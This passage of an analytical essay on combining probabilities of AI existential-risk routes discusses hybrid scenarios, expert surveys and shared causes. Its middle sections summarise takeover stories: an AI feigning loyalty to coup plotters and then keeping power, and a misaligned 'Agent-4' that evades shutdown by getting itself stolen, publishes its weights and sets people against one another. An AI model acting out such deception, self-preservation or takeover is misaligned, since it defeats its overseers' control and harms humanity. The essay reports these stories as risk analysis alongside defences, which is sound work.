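| Misuse: mass killing | A cheap weapon that can kill almost everyone, a willing user, and defences that come too late | Defences also improve, and survivors may rebuild |
| Misuse: seizure of power | One group with far stronger AI than all others, and worldwide rule that never ends | Opponents have obedient AI too |
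| Competition: war | A dispute that rivals can't settle, and weapons or a victory with permanent effects | Both sides usually gain from a settlement |
| Competition: production | Harm that no government stops before people can't survive | Owners and officials need food and air |
| Gradual erosion: lost influence | Institutions that no longer answer to people, and no successful resistance | Some people may stay in control, and slow change gives time to respond |
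| Gradual erosion: collapse | Many disruptions at once, and no recovery | Solving some of them may be enough |

A seizure of power could most clearly lead to a permanent result, because the people in charge would be trying to make it permanent. In the other cases, the result would be permanent only if the damage were too large to recover from or no one were able to undo it.

### Are competition and gradual erosion one route or two?

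The production web is an example of both competition and gradual loss of control, because competition drives it, nobody wants the result, and people lose influence as AI replaces them. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, which is also true of the competition route. Competition is also the usual explanation for why companies and governments would keep handing over decisions after seeing the danger.

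War over AI and gradual loss of influence can still happen without each other. Two governments that remain firmly under human control could fight a war over AI. Citizens of a single world government with no rivals could lose influence because they trusted AI more than one another, or because officials found it easier to approve what the systems proposed. A treaty that ended the race between states would therefore prevent the war but might not stop citizens from losing influence, while a law that kept people in charge of every institution might protect citizens but still leave two states free to fight.

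Competition and gradual loss of influence are therefore two routes that overlap heavily, and the production web falls in the overlap. Anyone who assigns a probability to each should count that scenario under only one of them. Sudden conflicts fit most naturally under competition, and slow displacement under gradual loss of influence, even when rivalry sustains the displacement.

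## Scenarios that combine misalignment with misuse or conflict

A misaligned AI system might be too weak to take over the world alone, and a would-be dictator might have too few supporters, but the two might succeed together. This would be a hybrid scenario, because the catastrophe would not happen if the system were aligned or if the dictator never tried to seize power.

Two routes can also lead to catastrophe at the same time without forming a hybrid. Suppose a misaligned system releases a deadly virus in the same week that two states go to war. If either event would have killed everyone, the outcome is overdetermined. If the virus would have killed everyone but the war would not, the war made no difference to the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki add that two failures with a common cause can occur together even though neither contributes to the other.

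A hybrid is harder to distinguish from a case where one route only makes another more likely. Suppose a race between companies raises the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI from 4% to 10%. Of every 100 possible futures with a race, ten end in such a catastrophe. If the race never prevents a catastrophe, four of the ten would have happened without it, so misalignment was sufficient in those cases. The other six would not have happened without the race, so they are hybrids. Racing therefore makes misalignment more dangerous across the 100 futures as a whole, but not every catastrophe among them is a hybrid.

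### A misaligned system with human allies

One danger described in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a coup carried out by AI that is loyal only to the plotters. If the AI is only pretending to be loyal, the coup could go as follows:

1. A leader plans a coup that most soldiers and officials would oppose.
2. The leader puts AI in charge of weapons, communications and administration.
3. Nobody supervises the AI properly. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post summarising the Forethought report, points out that the plotters can't easily use people for this, because most people oppose the plan.
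4. The coup succeeds, and the AI keeps the power for itself, either at once or when it no longer needs the leader.

This scenario is a hybrid only if people could have recovered from the leader's own rule, for example because it covered a single country. If the leader would have ruled the whole world forever, misuse alone would have been enough to cause a catastrophe. Another participant in the discussion asked whether a takeover counts as human or AI if the AIs are almost certain to end up in charge and are only using the leader temporarily. A hybrid takeover counts as both, because the AIs and the leader needed each other.

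The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tells a much more detailed story of this kind in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In the story, a misaligned American system called Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down. It could copy itself to other computers but would then have little computing power and no powerful allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with China's leading AI.

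After both countries stop using Agent-4, it publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. It also helps criminals and terrorists, which makes governments more dependent on it for fighting crime. Many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. Even so, the two AIs estimate only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on getting people to fight one another.

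In this scenario, Iran attacks an American company's data centre, and the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, so the war never starts. The AIs then settle for a secret deal that gives them three quarters of the universe beyond Earth. American restraint prevents a violent takeover, but humanity still permanently loses most of its potential, which is an existential catastrophe.

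People could stop this type of hybrid at several earlier points. Better security could stop the theft, and governments could refuse to let AI control their weapons. In the story, the United States offers other countries a share of its computing power if they allow inspections of their data centres, and many accept. *AI-enabled coups* also recommends alignment audits and monitoring, which could reveal that a system is secretly loyal to a person or has aims of its own.

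### Deploying a system known to be unsafe

A government might knowingly use a dangerous AI system because it fears defeat more than it fears the system. Suppose two rival states each have a 50% chance of losing a war. Either could give an unsafe AI system control of its forces, which would cut its chance of losing to 20% if the other state had no such system. But each system would have a 5% chance of escaping control and destroying both states.

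Suppose two evenly matched states are in conflict, and each can use an AI system that would raise its chance of winning to 80% but has a 5% chance of escaping control and destroying both. If a government considers defeat as bad as destruction, using the system reduces its chance of disaster from 50% to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). It has even more reason to use one if its rival already does, because it would otherwise lose 80% of the time. So both states use AI and are evenly matched again, but there is now a chance of about 10% (1 − 0.95²) that at least one system escapes. Both are worse off than if neither had used AI. This catastrophe depends on both the rivalry that motivates the states to use AI and the misalignment that makes it dangerous, so removing either would prevent it.

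*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts could make loss of control over AI more likely. War makes delay dangerous, so armies may accept weaker alignment. A government short of staff may also let AI read secret intelligence and issue orders. Failures then become harder to notice and reverse, partly because armies build their infrastructure around the systems they adopted early.

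Kempkey and colleagues consider this the most speculative part of their work and give no probabilities for it. Commanders may prefer reliable systems, since a malfunction can lose a battle. Safety measures might also reduce performance only slightly, in which case nobody would gain by giving them up. And the argument applies only if combatants can get AI capable enough to escape control.

There is better evidence that governments will accept some misalignment in order to move faster. In an AI strategy memo dated January 9, 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient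 AI Development*, Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment", which could mean anything from occasional mistakes to a hidden wish for power. The memo is therefore evidence of the motive this scenario requires, but not evidence that any government would use a system it expected to rebel. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that armies already use AI systems that fall far below the safety standards of other fields.

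A peace settlement or an arms treaty would remove the reason to deploy such systems. If the rivalry continues, armies can still test a system before using it, limit what it controls, and keep the ability to fight without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes another American policy that makes some of these safeguards a condition of contracts, requiring AI to be reliable, robust and steerable to the commander's intent. But the January memo also created a board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, so safeguards are probably harder to drop if they are written into law.

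### A stolen or altered system

In the third type, somebody steals a model or tampers with its training in order to control it, but it escapes. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worries about hackers who impersonate a trusted employee or secretly alter the training code. The thief may not know about dangerous tendencies that the original developer was containing, and the alteration may create new ones. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because thieves can't ask the model's developers for help.

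The same post tells a short story about Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of an American AI project, who orders AI systems to make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next until the army's robots have it, and Reeves overthrows the government. In the story every transfer works. If each had an independent 95% chance of working, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. In the other 40% or so of cases, Reeves would command a robot army that might be loyal to nobody. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing, since Reeves had the systems built to pass security tests while hiding their real loyalties.

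The best time to interrupt this scenario is before anyone releases the system. In the AI Futures Project's story, the authorities remove Agent-4 from the major websites, but by then any government with enough computing power can run it. Companies can also reduce the number of models worth stealing. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that they make versions that obey every request only when a test requires one, and delete them afterwards.

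### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Hybrids can also combine many smaller problems. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines how a set of interacting harms could end in existential catastrophe. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that in the coming decades no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has insatiable goals. AI nevertheless becomes much more capable and spreads throughout society. The model then makes three claims:

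- HARMS: AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- INTERACTION: together, these do much more damage than the sum of what each would do separately.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined damage is enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

Bales admits that anyone could lengthen the list of harms by counting Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's, so the harms have to be divided in a natural and useful way.

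The main argument for INTERACTION is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals, and people grow tired of responding. The rich, who hold much of the power, can shelter in private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

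Suppose a city's hospitals can treat 100 emergency patients a day. They could treat everyone in a disease outbreak that brings in 60 patients a day, or in a cyberattack that injures 60 people a day and reduces the hospitals' capacity to 70. But if both happen at once, 120 people a day need treatment and the hospitals can treat only 70, so 50 go untreated.

Harms can also reinforce one another. Disinformation might damage the economy, for instance, and people who lose their jobs as a result might be easier to mislead. If each round of such a loop does half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm, and if each does 90% as much, the total is ten times the original.

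Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A few people or countries might gain lasting control, much as in the misuse route, or competing AI systems might come to make most decisions with nobody in charge, much as in the gradual erosion route. The third, a takeover by misaligned AI, is the clearest hybrid. If a few leaders already hold most of the power and rely on AI to exercise it, the AI needs less ability to seize the rest, and a weakened society is less able to stop it.

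Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study. The paper doesn't try to show that such a catastrophe is more likely than not, or even that the risk already calls for action. It deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, as NASA does when planning a space mission. Bales acknowledges that harms can also offset one another, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents worse ones. CATASTROPHE also doesn't require the interactions to make the difference between survival and disaster, so a polycrisis isn't always a hybrid. Bales sees the model as complementing Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

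### Research on interactions

Testing each AI system separately can miss dangers that arise between systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these dangers into three kinds: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals fight, and agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Small errors that would be acceptable in one system can build up in a network, and a group of agents may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.

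This work explains how hybrids could arise but doesn't estimate how probable they are. Kempkey and colleagues use formulas for war and terrorism that multiply factors such as the rate of attempted attacks and the chance of success. But they don't model how the pathways affect one another, and they note that this could bias the result in either direction. Separate estimates understate the combined danger when pathways reinforce each other, but people may count the same danger twice when pathways share a cause.

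### More risk, but more ways to prevent it

A misaligned system and a coup carried out with obedient AI could together cause an existential catastrophe even if people would certainly survive either one alone, so checking each route separately would miss the risk. Suppose 30% of futures contain a dangerous misaligned system, 20% contain an attempted coup, and the system manages to exploit the coup half of the time when both occur. If the system and the coup are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 3% (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5). If misaligned systems encourage coups, so that 60% of the futures with such a system contain one, the chance is 9%.

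Hybrids therefore raise the total risk, unless an estimate for one of the routes already includes them. They also count against premise 2, that each route is sufficient. In this example, either reliable alignment or preventing all coups would alone reduce the risk to zero. If most catastrophes were hybrids, the total risk could be high without being hard to reduce.

Prevention is harder than this suggests, for two reasons. First, many different parties may be able to provide the help a scenario requires. Agent-4, for example, loses the United States and China as hosts and finds a dozen other countries. Blocking one ally may therefore not be enough, because the system may just turn to another. Second, closing one route to catastrophe can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in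 principle some approaches need not.

### Are these stories too detailed to be likely?

A sceptic can reply that combined stories sound more probable than they are. Every added detail makes a story less likely, but people can find the more detailed story easier to believe, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a story has six essential steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 12% chance. The AI Futures Project's story has more than six such steps. Daniel Kokotajlo of the project finds the story's events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he adds that similar things happen quite often in the group's simulation exercises.

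This is a strong objection to any particular story, but hybrid scenarios as a class don't depend on Agent-4 or on an attack by Iran. Many different factions could help a misaligned system, and many different wars could lead a government to use one. An estimate for the whole class should therefore start from the conditions its stories share: a dangerously misaligned system, people who give it something it lacks, and a failure to stop it in time.

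## Adding up the routes without counting twice

The total risk must count every catastrophic future exactly once. Adding the routes' separate probabilities counts some futures twice and leaves out hybrids that combine parts of several routes.

### Inclusion and exclusion

Let A mean that misalignment would end in catastrophe even if every other route were closed, and let B mean the same for misuse. The inclusion–exclusion rule is

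P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Route A occurs in ten of them, route B occurs in ten, and both occur in four. Adding ten and ten gives 20, but this counts the four shared futures twice, so at least one route occurs in 16. If the routes were independent, both would occur in only one future (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), and the total would be 19.

With three routes, a future in which all of them would suffice appears three times in the sum. Subtracting each pair removes it three times, so it has to go back in once. With four routes, the rule subtracts the pairs, adds the triples and subtracts the single case where all four would suffice. In the running example of four independent routes at 10% each, this gives

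0.4 − 0.06 + 0.004 − 0.0001 = 0.3439,

the same 34% as multiplying the chances of avoiding each route. Stopping after one, two or three terms gives 40%, 34% and 34.4%. These are alternately too high and too low, and Adler (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union*, notes that this pattern holds for any number of events. It is a useful fact, because people may have some idea of how often two routes overlap but can hardly estimate how often three do.

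### When nobody knows the overlap

Even with no information about overlap, the total can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ total risk ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

In the running example, these limits are 10% and 40%. The total is 10% if the same ten futures out of 100 are dangerous on all four routes, and 40% if no future is dangerous on more than one. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, calls these limits sharp, which means nobody can narrow them without knowing more than the individual probabilities.

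A critic who shows that the routes are strongly correlated can bring the total down to 10% but no further. The sum of four probabilities is at most four times the largest, so disagreement about overlap can change the total by at most a factor of four. Disagreement about the individual routes can change it far more. The two readers of *What Failure Looks Like*, for example, gave estimates that differed by a factor of 900.

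Knowing how much each pair of routes overlaps narrows the range. Suppose each of the six pairs overlaps in three futures out of 100. If it is the same three futures every time, all four routes would lead to catastrophe in those three, and each route would have seven more futures to itself, for a total of 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. If instead no more than two routes lead to catastrophe in any future, the pairs account for 18 futures and each route has one more to itself, for a total of 18 + 4 × 1 = 22. The range is then 22–31%, compared with 10–40% before.

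### Sufficient or first

"The risk from misuse is 10%" can mean that misuse would lead to catastrophe in 10% of futures if the other routes were closed, or that in 10% of futures misuse leads to catastrophe before any other route does. Only probabilities of the first kind can add up to more than 100% across routes, because several routes can be sufficient in the same future but only one can come first.

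Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who can leave a treatment in several ways. Beuscart, Pagniez and colleagues (2012), in *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis*, followed 383 kidney patients who might die, move to another type of dialysis or receive a transplant. A standard method considers one outcome at a time and treats a patient who leaves for another reason as if observation had merely stopped. It gave five-year probabilities of 50% for death, 59% for a change of dialysis and 39% for a transplant, which add up to 148%. When the researchers counted only each patient's first outcome, they got 30%, 32% and 26%, which add up to 100% with the 12% of patients who had none of these outcomes.

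The higher figures don't reliably show what would happen if the other outcomes were impossible. Beuscart and colleagues tested this with two simulated clinics whose patients had identical survival times, except that one clinic offered transplants. The standard method gave a higher probability of death at that clinic, by as much as 18 percentage points after ten years. The method assumes that patients who get transplants would otherwise have faced the same risk as those who remain, but transplant patients are younger and healthier. Estimates of what AI misuse would do if misalignment were solved have the same weakness. The futures in which misalignment would have caused a catastrophe first may differ from the rest, and nobody can observe what misuse would have done in them.

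### Four large risks

The difference is easiest to see with high probabilities. Suppose the chances that each route would suffice are 60% for misalignment, 50% for misuse, 40% for competition and 30% for gradual erosion. They sum to 180%, which is impossible as a total but not as a set of separate estimates. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084,

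so the total risk is 91.6%. Another way to get this figure is to go down the list and count, for each route, only the futures that the earlier routes have left:

| Route | Chance of sufficing | Futures left, out of 100 | Futures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Misuse | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Competition | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Gradual erosion | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Total | | | 91.6 |

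The order doesn't affect the total. Starting from the bottom of the list gives 30 + 28 + 21 + 12.6, which is also 91.6. But the order changes how much each route seems to contribute. Misalignment adds 60 futures when it comes first and 12.6 when it comes last. The 3.6 for gradual erosion therefore understates the danger of that route, which would still pose a 30% risk if people eliminated the other three routes.

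Each contribution equals the chance that its route comes first only if the routes always strike in the order listed. Otherwise, estimating that chance requires information about timing. For example, if misalignment has a 60% chance of being enough to cause a catastrophe, misuse has a 50% chance, and the two are independent, both would be enough in 30 futures out of 100. If each comes first in half of those 30, misalignment comes first in 45 futures overall and misuse in 35. These add up to 80 futures out of 100, which is the total risk from the two.

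Going down the list also works when the routes are not independent, as long as each new estimate assumes that the earlier routes did not lead to catastrophe. Suppose the chance of misuse is 30% instead of 50% in the 40 futures where misalignment would not cause a catastrophe. Misuse then adds 12 futures instead of 20, and the two routes together give 72%. Misuse might instead be more likely in those futures, because AI that reliably obeys is more useful to people with bad intentions. If the chance were 60%, the two routes would give 84%.

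The calculation assumes that trouble on one route never makes catastrophe by another less likely. If a failed attack with an AI-designed virus led governments to ban the most dangerous systems, for example, the ban might prevent a takeover that would otherwise have succeeded. The total risk would then be lower than calculated.

### Multiplying the chances that safeguards fail

Cappelen and colleagues instead calculate the total risk from the ways humanity could survive, using the four "survival stories" described earlier. They compare the method to tossing up to four weighted coins, one for each story. Humanity survives at the first head and is destroyed if all four land tails, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of tails. Each story's chance of success is conditional on the failure of the earlier ones, so the method doesn't require the stories to be independent.

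Their examples cover almost the whole range of opinion:

| Person | Scientific barriers | Worldwide ban | Compatible goals | Detection and disabling | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
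| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist gives each safeguard nine times the pessimist's chance of working, and so gets a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. Someone who is unsure, and gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working, gets a probability of destruction between about 32% and 81%.

Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the first two safeguards, which keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that both fail. To bring the risk below 5%, the other two must together have more than a 75% chance of saving humanity if the first two fail. They think the difficulties facing each safeguard make such confidence hard to justify. This is a fair challenge to an optimist, but the 80% is an assumption, and a reader with more confidence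 in scientific barriers can reject it.

They also distinguish two senses in which a safeguard can save humanity, roughly being enough to save it and being the first to do so. In their analogy, two companies might each send a boat to rescue a person stranded on an island. If both boats come, the person leaves on one of them, but either would have been enough. The calculation depends on the chance that the second company sends a boat if the first doesn't.

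### An upper and a lower limit

Dung replied that this method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because people may survive in a way that nobody put on the list. Adding a fifth item called "any other way of surviving" would formally complete the list, but nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. A list of ways to be destroyed gives only a lower limit, because it may leave out some of the dangers. Dung recommends making both estimates, and adding up the destruction scenarios conditionally too, so that each is counted only in futures where the earlier ones don't happen. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

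Suppose someone gives each of four independent routes a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and also, like the moderate optimist, gives each of the four safeguards a 50% chance of working. Each set of figures sounds modest, but the first implies a risk of at least 34% and the second a risk of at most 6.25%. Part of the gap might come from definitions, since Cappelen and colleagues don't count a loss of political control by itself, but the rest would mean that the two sets of estimates contradict each other.

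Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list to a list of reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison rather favors their case, because people know from repeated experience why guests miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligent AI.

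The two limits also account only for omissions from the lists. The lower limit may be too high if people overrate the listed dangers, and the upper limit may be too low if a listed safeguard doesn't guarantee survival. For example, Cappelen and colleagues mention that a race over AI could lead the United States and China into a nuclear war before anyone built a powerful system, in which case scientific barriers to building one would not have saved the war's victims.

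The same problem arises if "compatible goals" means only that AI does what its owners want. The moderate optimist expects this safeguard to be the one that works in 12.5% of futures. If a tenth of those futures ended in catastrophic misuse, the risk would rise from 6.25% to 7.5%. For the calculation to give an upper limit on the total risk, it must count a safeguard as working only if it holds against all four routes.

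### Dividing the outcomes instead

Another way to avoid double counting is to divide the possible outcomes into groups that can't overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki did this in October 2026. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let Q be the probability that people avoid every existential outcome after C has happened. Then

existential risk = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C).

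The last term covers cases such as a gradual, permanent loss of influence without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe, a 70% chance of avoiding permanent loss if one occurs, and a 4% chance of permanent loss without one. The existential risk is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.04, or 10%. Every future either contains such a catastrophe or doesn't, so the two terms can't overlap, even if their causes are closely connected.

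Q covers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against estimating the chance of avoiding each one and multiplying the results, since the outcomes may share causes. They also point out that Q can get worse while people become safer. In the example, 20 of every 100 futures have a catastrophe, and six of those catastrophes lead to permanent loss. If a new safeguard prevented one of those six and seven of the 14 recoverable ones, five of the remaining 12 catastrophes would lead to permanent loss. That is about 42%, up from 30%, although five futures in 100 would end in permanent loss instead of six.

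The division by outcome doesn't show how much of the risk comes from misuse or misalignment. For that, the framework has a separate score for each pathway, based on such factors as the system's abilities and the weakness of safeguards. It doesn't combine the scores into a probability, because they are not probabilities, the pathways can overlap, and combining them would require "explicit treatment of overlap and dependence", which it doesn't attempt. Leaving out a numerical total is right, as it would have had no basis. But without one, the framework can't be used to determine whether premise 4, that the total risk is high, is true.

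### What surveys of experts have asked

The best-known attempt to divide the risk among scenarios is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). The survey, conducted in August 2020, asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. The scenarios were a rapid takeover by one hostile system, a collapse caused by many influence-seeking AIs, a slow loss of influence to AIs that pursue easily measured goals, war, and deliberate misuse. A sixth option covered everything else. Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 replied.

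To keep the scenarios from overlapping, the organisers defined the slow loss of influence to exclude cases where either of the first two scenarios also occurred, and misuse to exclude attacks in a war that would not have happened without AI. They later acknowledged that they had not fully solved the problem.

The median answers for the five scenarios ranged only from 10% to 12.5%, but individual researchers disagreed widely. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, while every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. That supports Dung's view that lists of dangers leave out a good deal, though it is hard to know what respondents had in mind, because most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up.

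These answers are shares of a catastrophe that respondents were told to assume. If a respondent puts the total risk at 20% and gives misuse a 15% share, misuse accounts for 3 percentage points. Adding the shares therefore can't show that the total is high. The shares also don't show how dangerous a scenario would be by itself. In the example with four large risks, if gradual erosion always came last, it would account for about 4% of all catastrophes, even though it would have a 30% chance of causing one if the other routes were closed.

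Surveys of the total risk ask for it directly instead of adding up separate routes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The researchers did not have to say how it would happen, so they could not count any route twice, but their answers do not show which routes matter.

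*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on the probability that each of 24 categories of AI risk, considered separately, would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030. An event counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so most such events would fall short of existential catastrophe.

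Experts estimated the probability of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. The five categories rated most severe received these estimates: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. These add up to about 90%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% if the categories were independent and 21.5% if they overlapped completely. The overlap is certainly large, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both of the first two categories. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that experts think at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the survey never asked for that probability and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Different experts also rated different categories,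 so even the upper and lower limits are approximate.

### A procedure for adding routes

Someone who wants a total for the four routes can get one as follows:

1. Choose one definition of catastrophe and one period, and use them throughout. Saeri and colleagues' figures cover five years, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand, so their numbers can't go into the same sum.
2. Put the routes in any order, and estimate the chance that the first would suffice if the others were closed.
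3. For each later route, estimate the chance that it would suffice in the futures where none of the earlier ones would. Multiply this by the share of futures still left, and add the result to the total.
4. Put hybrids after all the single routes. Estimate how often two or more routes together would cause a catastrophe in the futures where none would do so alone.
5. Finish with an allowance for routes that nobody has thought of, and label it as a guess.
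6. Compare the result with an estimate based on survival stories. If they conflict, look for the mistake before using either.

In the running example, the single routes cause no catastrophe in 65.61% of futures. If hybrids cause a catastrophe in 5% of these, they add about 3.3 percentage points to the total risk. If unknown routes cause a catastrophe in 2% of what remains, they add about 1.2 more, and the total rises from 34% to about 39%.

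The sum of the separate probabilities is an upper limit on the total risk only if it includes hybrids, so hybrids need their own entry. In the earlier example of a misaligned system that exploits a coup, the probabilities of the two routes add up to zero, but the risk is 3%. If the estimate for misalignment already covers such cases, the entry for hybrids should leave them out.

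## Causes the routes have in common

The 34% total in the running example assumes that the four routes are independent, but some conditions make several routes more likely at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three: racing, the spread of powerful AI to many actors, and new technologies the world isn't ready for. Sienicki and Sienicki score each pathway separately, but the scores share three variables: the capability of AI, its access to the outside world, and the weakness of safeguards. They assign no values, so the scores point to possible shared causes but don't measure their strength.

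### How the drivers affect each route

| Driver | Misalignment | Misuse | Competition | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in capability | Systems outgrow the methods that kept them aligned | Weapons arrive before defences | A rival's coming advantage is a reason to attack now | AI replaces people before laws adapt |
| Race pressure | Developers skip tests and miss warning signs | Developers neglect security and safeguards | States refuse limits on their own AI | Organisations that keep people in charge fall behind |
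| Weak institutions | Nobody enforces safety standards | Nobody stops the plotters | Treaties fail | Nobody protects people's influence |
| AI in few hands | Fewer developers can make a fatal mistake | Fewer small attackers, but an easier seizure of power | Excluded states may feel threatened | Most people have little economic power |
| AI in many hands | More developers can make a fatal mistake | More small attackers, but a harder seizure of power | More parties have to agree | More people may keep some power |
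| Poor understanding of models | Developers can't recognise bad aims | AI is harder to safeguard, but also less reliable for a plotter | Rivals can't verify each other's systems | People can't check the advice they follow |

Fast growth in capability matters for every route because safeguards take time to build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. At least four of the techniques could break down if capabilities grew too far or jumped suddenly. One uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and a big enough jump would leave the supervisor unable to give useful feedback. But Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume that acceleration makes people less safe overall, because AI that accelerates research may also produce better tests and defences.

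In a race, a developer who stops to investigate a warning sign may lose. Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that a race also pushes developers towards safety techniques that tend to fail together. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are expensive, and private companies are unlikely to pay for them because they fear falling behind. The cheap techniques that companies prefer have almost all their weaknesses in common with each other.

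Weak institutions probably affect some routes more than others. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that America's legislature and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than its executive, so they may be unable to restrain a government that turns AI on its opponents. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that social conditions have less influence on a sudden takeover, because no institution could restrain a hostile system already strong enough to overpower humanity. Institutions could still stop a company from releasing such a system.

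### A good world and a bad one

A simple way to allow for shared drivers is to choose a state of the world first, and then treat the routes as independent within it. If state s has probability P(s), and route i has probability pᵢ(s) in that state, then

total risk = 1 − Σₛ P(s) × (1 − p₁(s)) × … × (1 − pₙ(s)).

The state can be something people could change, such as the quality of government, or a fact nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is.

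Call a route "open" in a particular future if it would be sufficient for catastrophe there. Suppose there is a one in six chance that the world is badly governed, in which case each of the four routes has a 50% chance of being open. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each route still averages 10%, because 1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 2% = 10%. But the total risk is

1/6 × (1 − 0.5⁴) + 5/6 × (1 − 0.98⁴) = 0.156 + 0.065 = 0.221,

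or about 22%, compared with 34% for independent routes.

| Open routes | Independent routes | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 77.9% |
| Exactly one | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| Two or more | 5.2% | 11.7% |

In both cases, 100 futures contain an average of 40 open routes. A shared driver concentrates these routes in fewer futures. Because one open route is enough for catastrophe, this means fewer catastrophes, but more of them have several open routes. If the routes are independent, about 85% of catastrophes have only one open route and could be prevented by closing it, compared with only 47% with the shared driver.

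Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that rejecting one risk gives little reason to reject the others. In the model, however, learning that the misuse route is closed lowers the probability of the competition route from 10% to about 6%, because a closed route is evidence of a well-governed world. How far it should fall depends on the reason for rejecting misuse. If a critic thinks deadly viruses are too hard to make, that gives no reason to think war is less likely. But a critic who thinks governments would catch the plotters is relying on good government, which would make the other routes less likely too.

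The 22% is a weighted average of the total risk in two possible worlds, 94% in the badly governed one and 8% in the other. Halving the chance of bad government, from one in six to one in twelve, would cut that average to about 15% without closing any route completely.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in machinery. The textbook *Risk Assessment* calls dependence between components "positive" if the failure of one makes another more likely to fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components.

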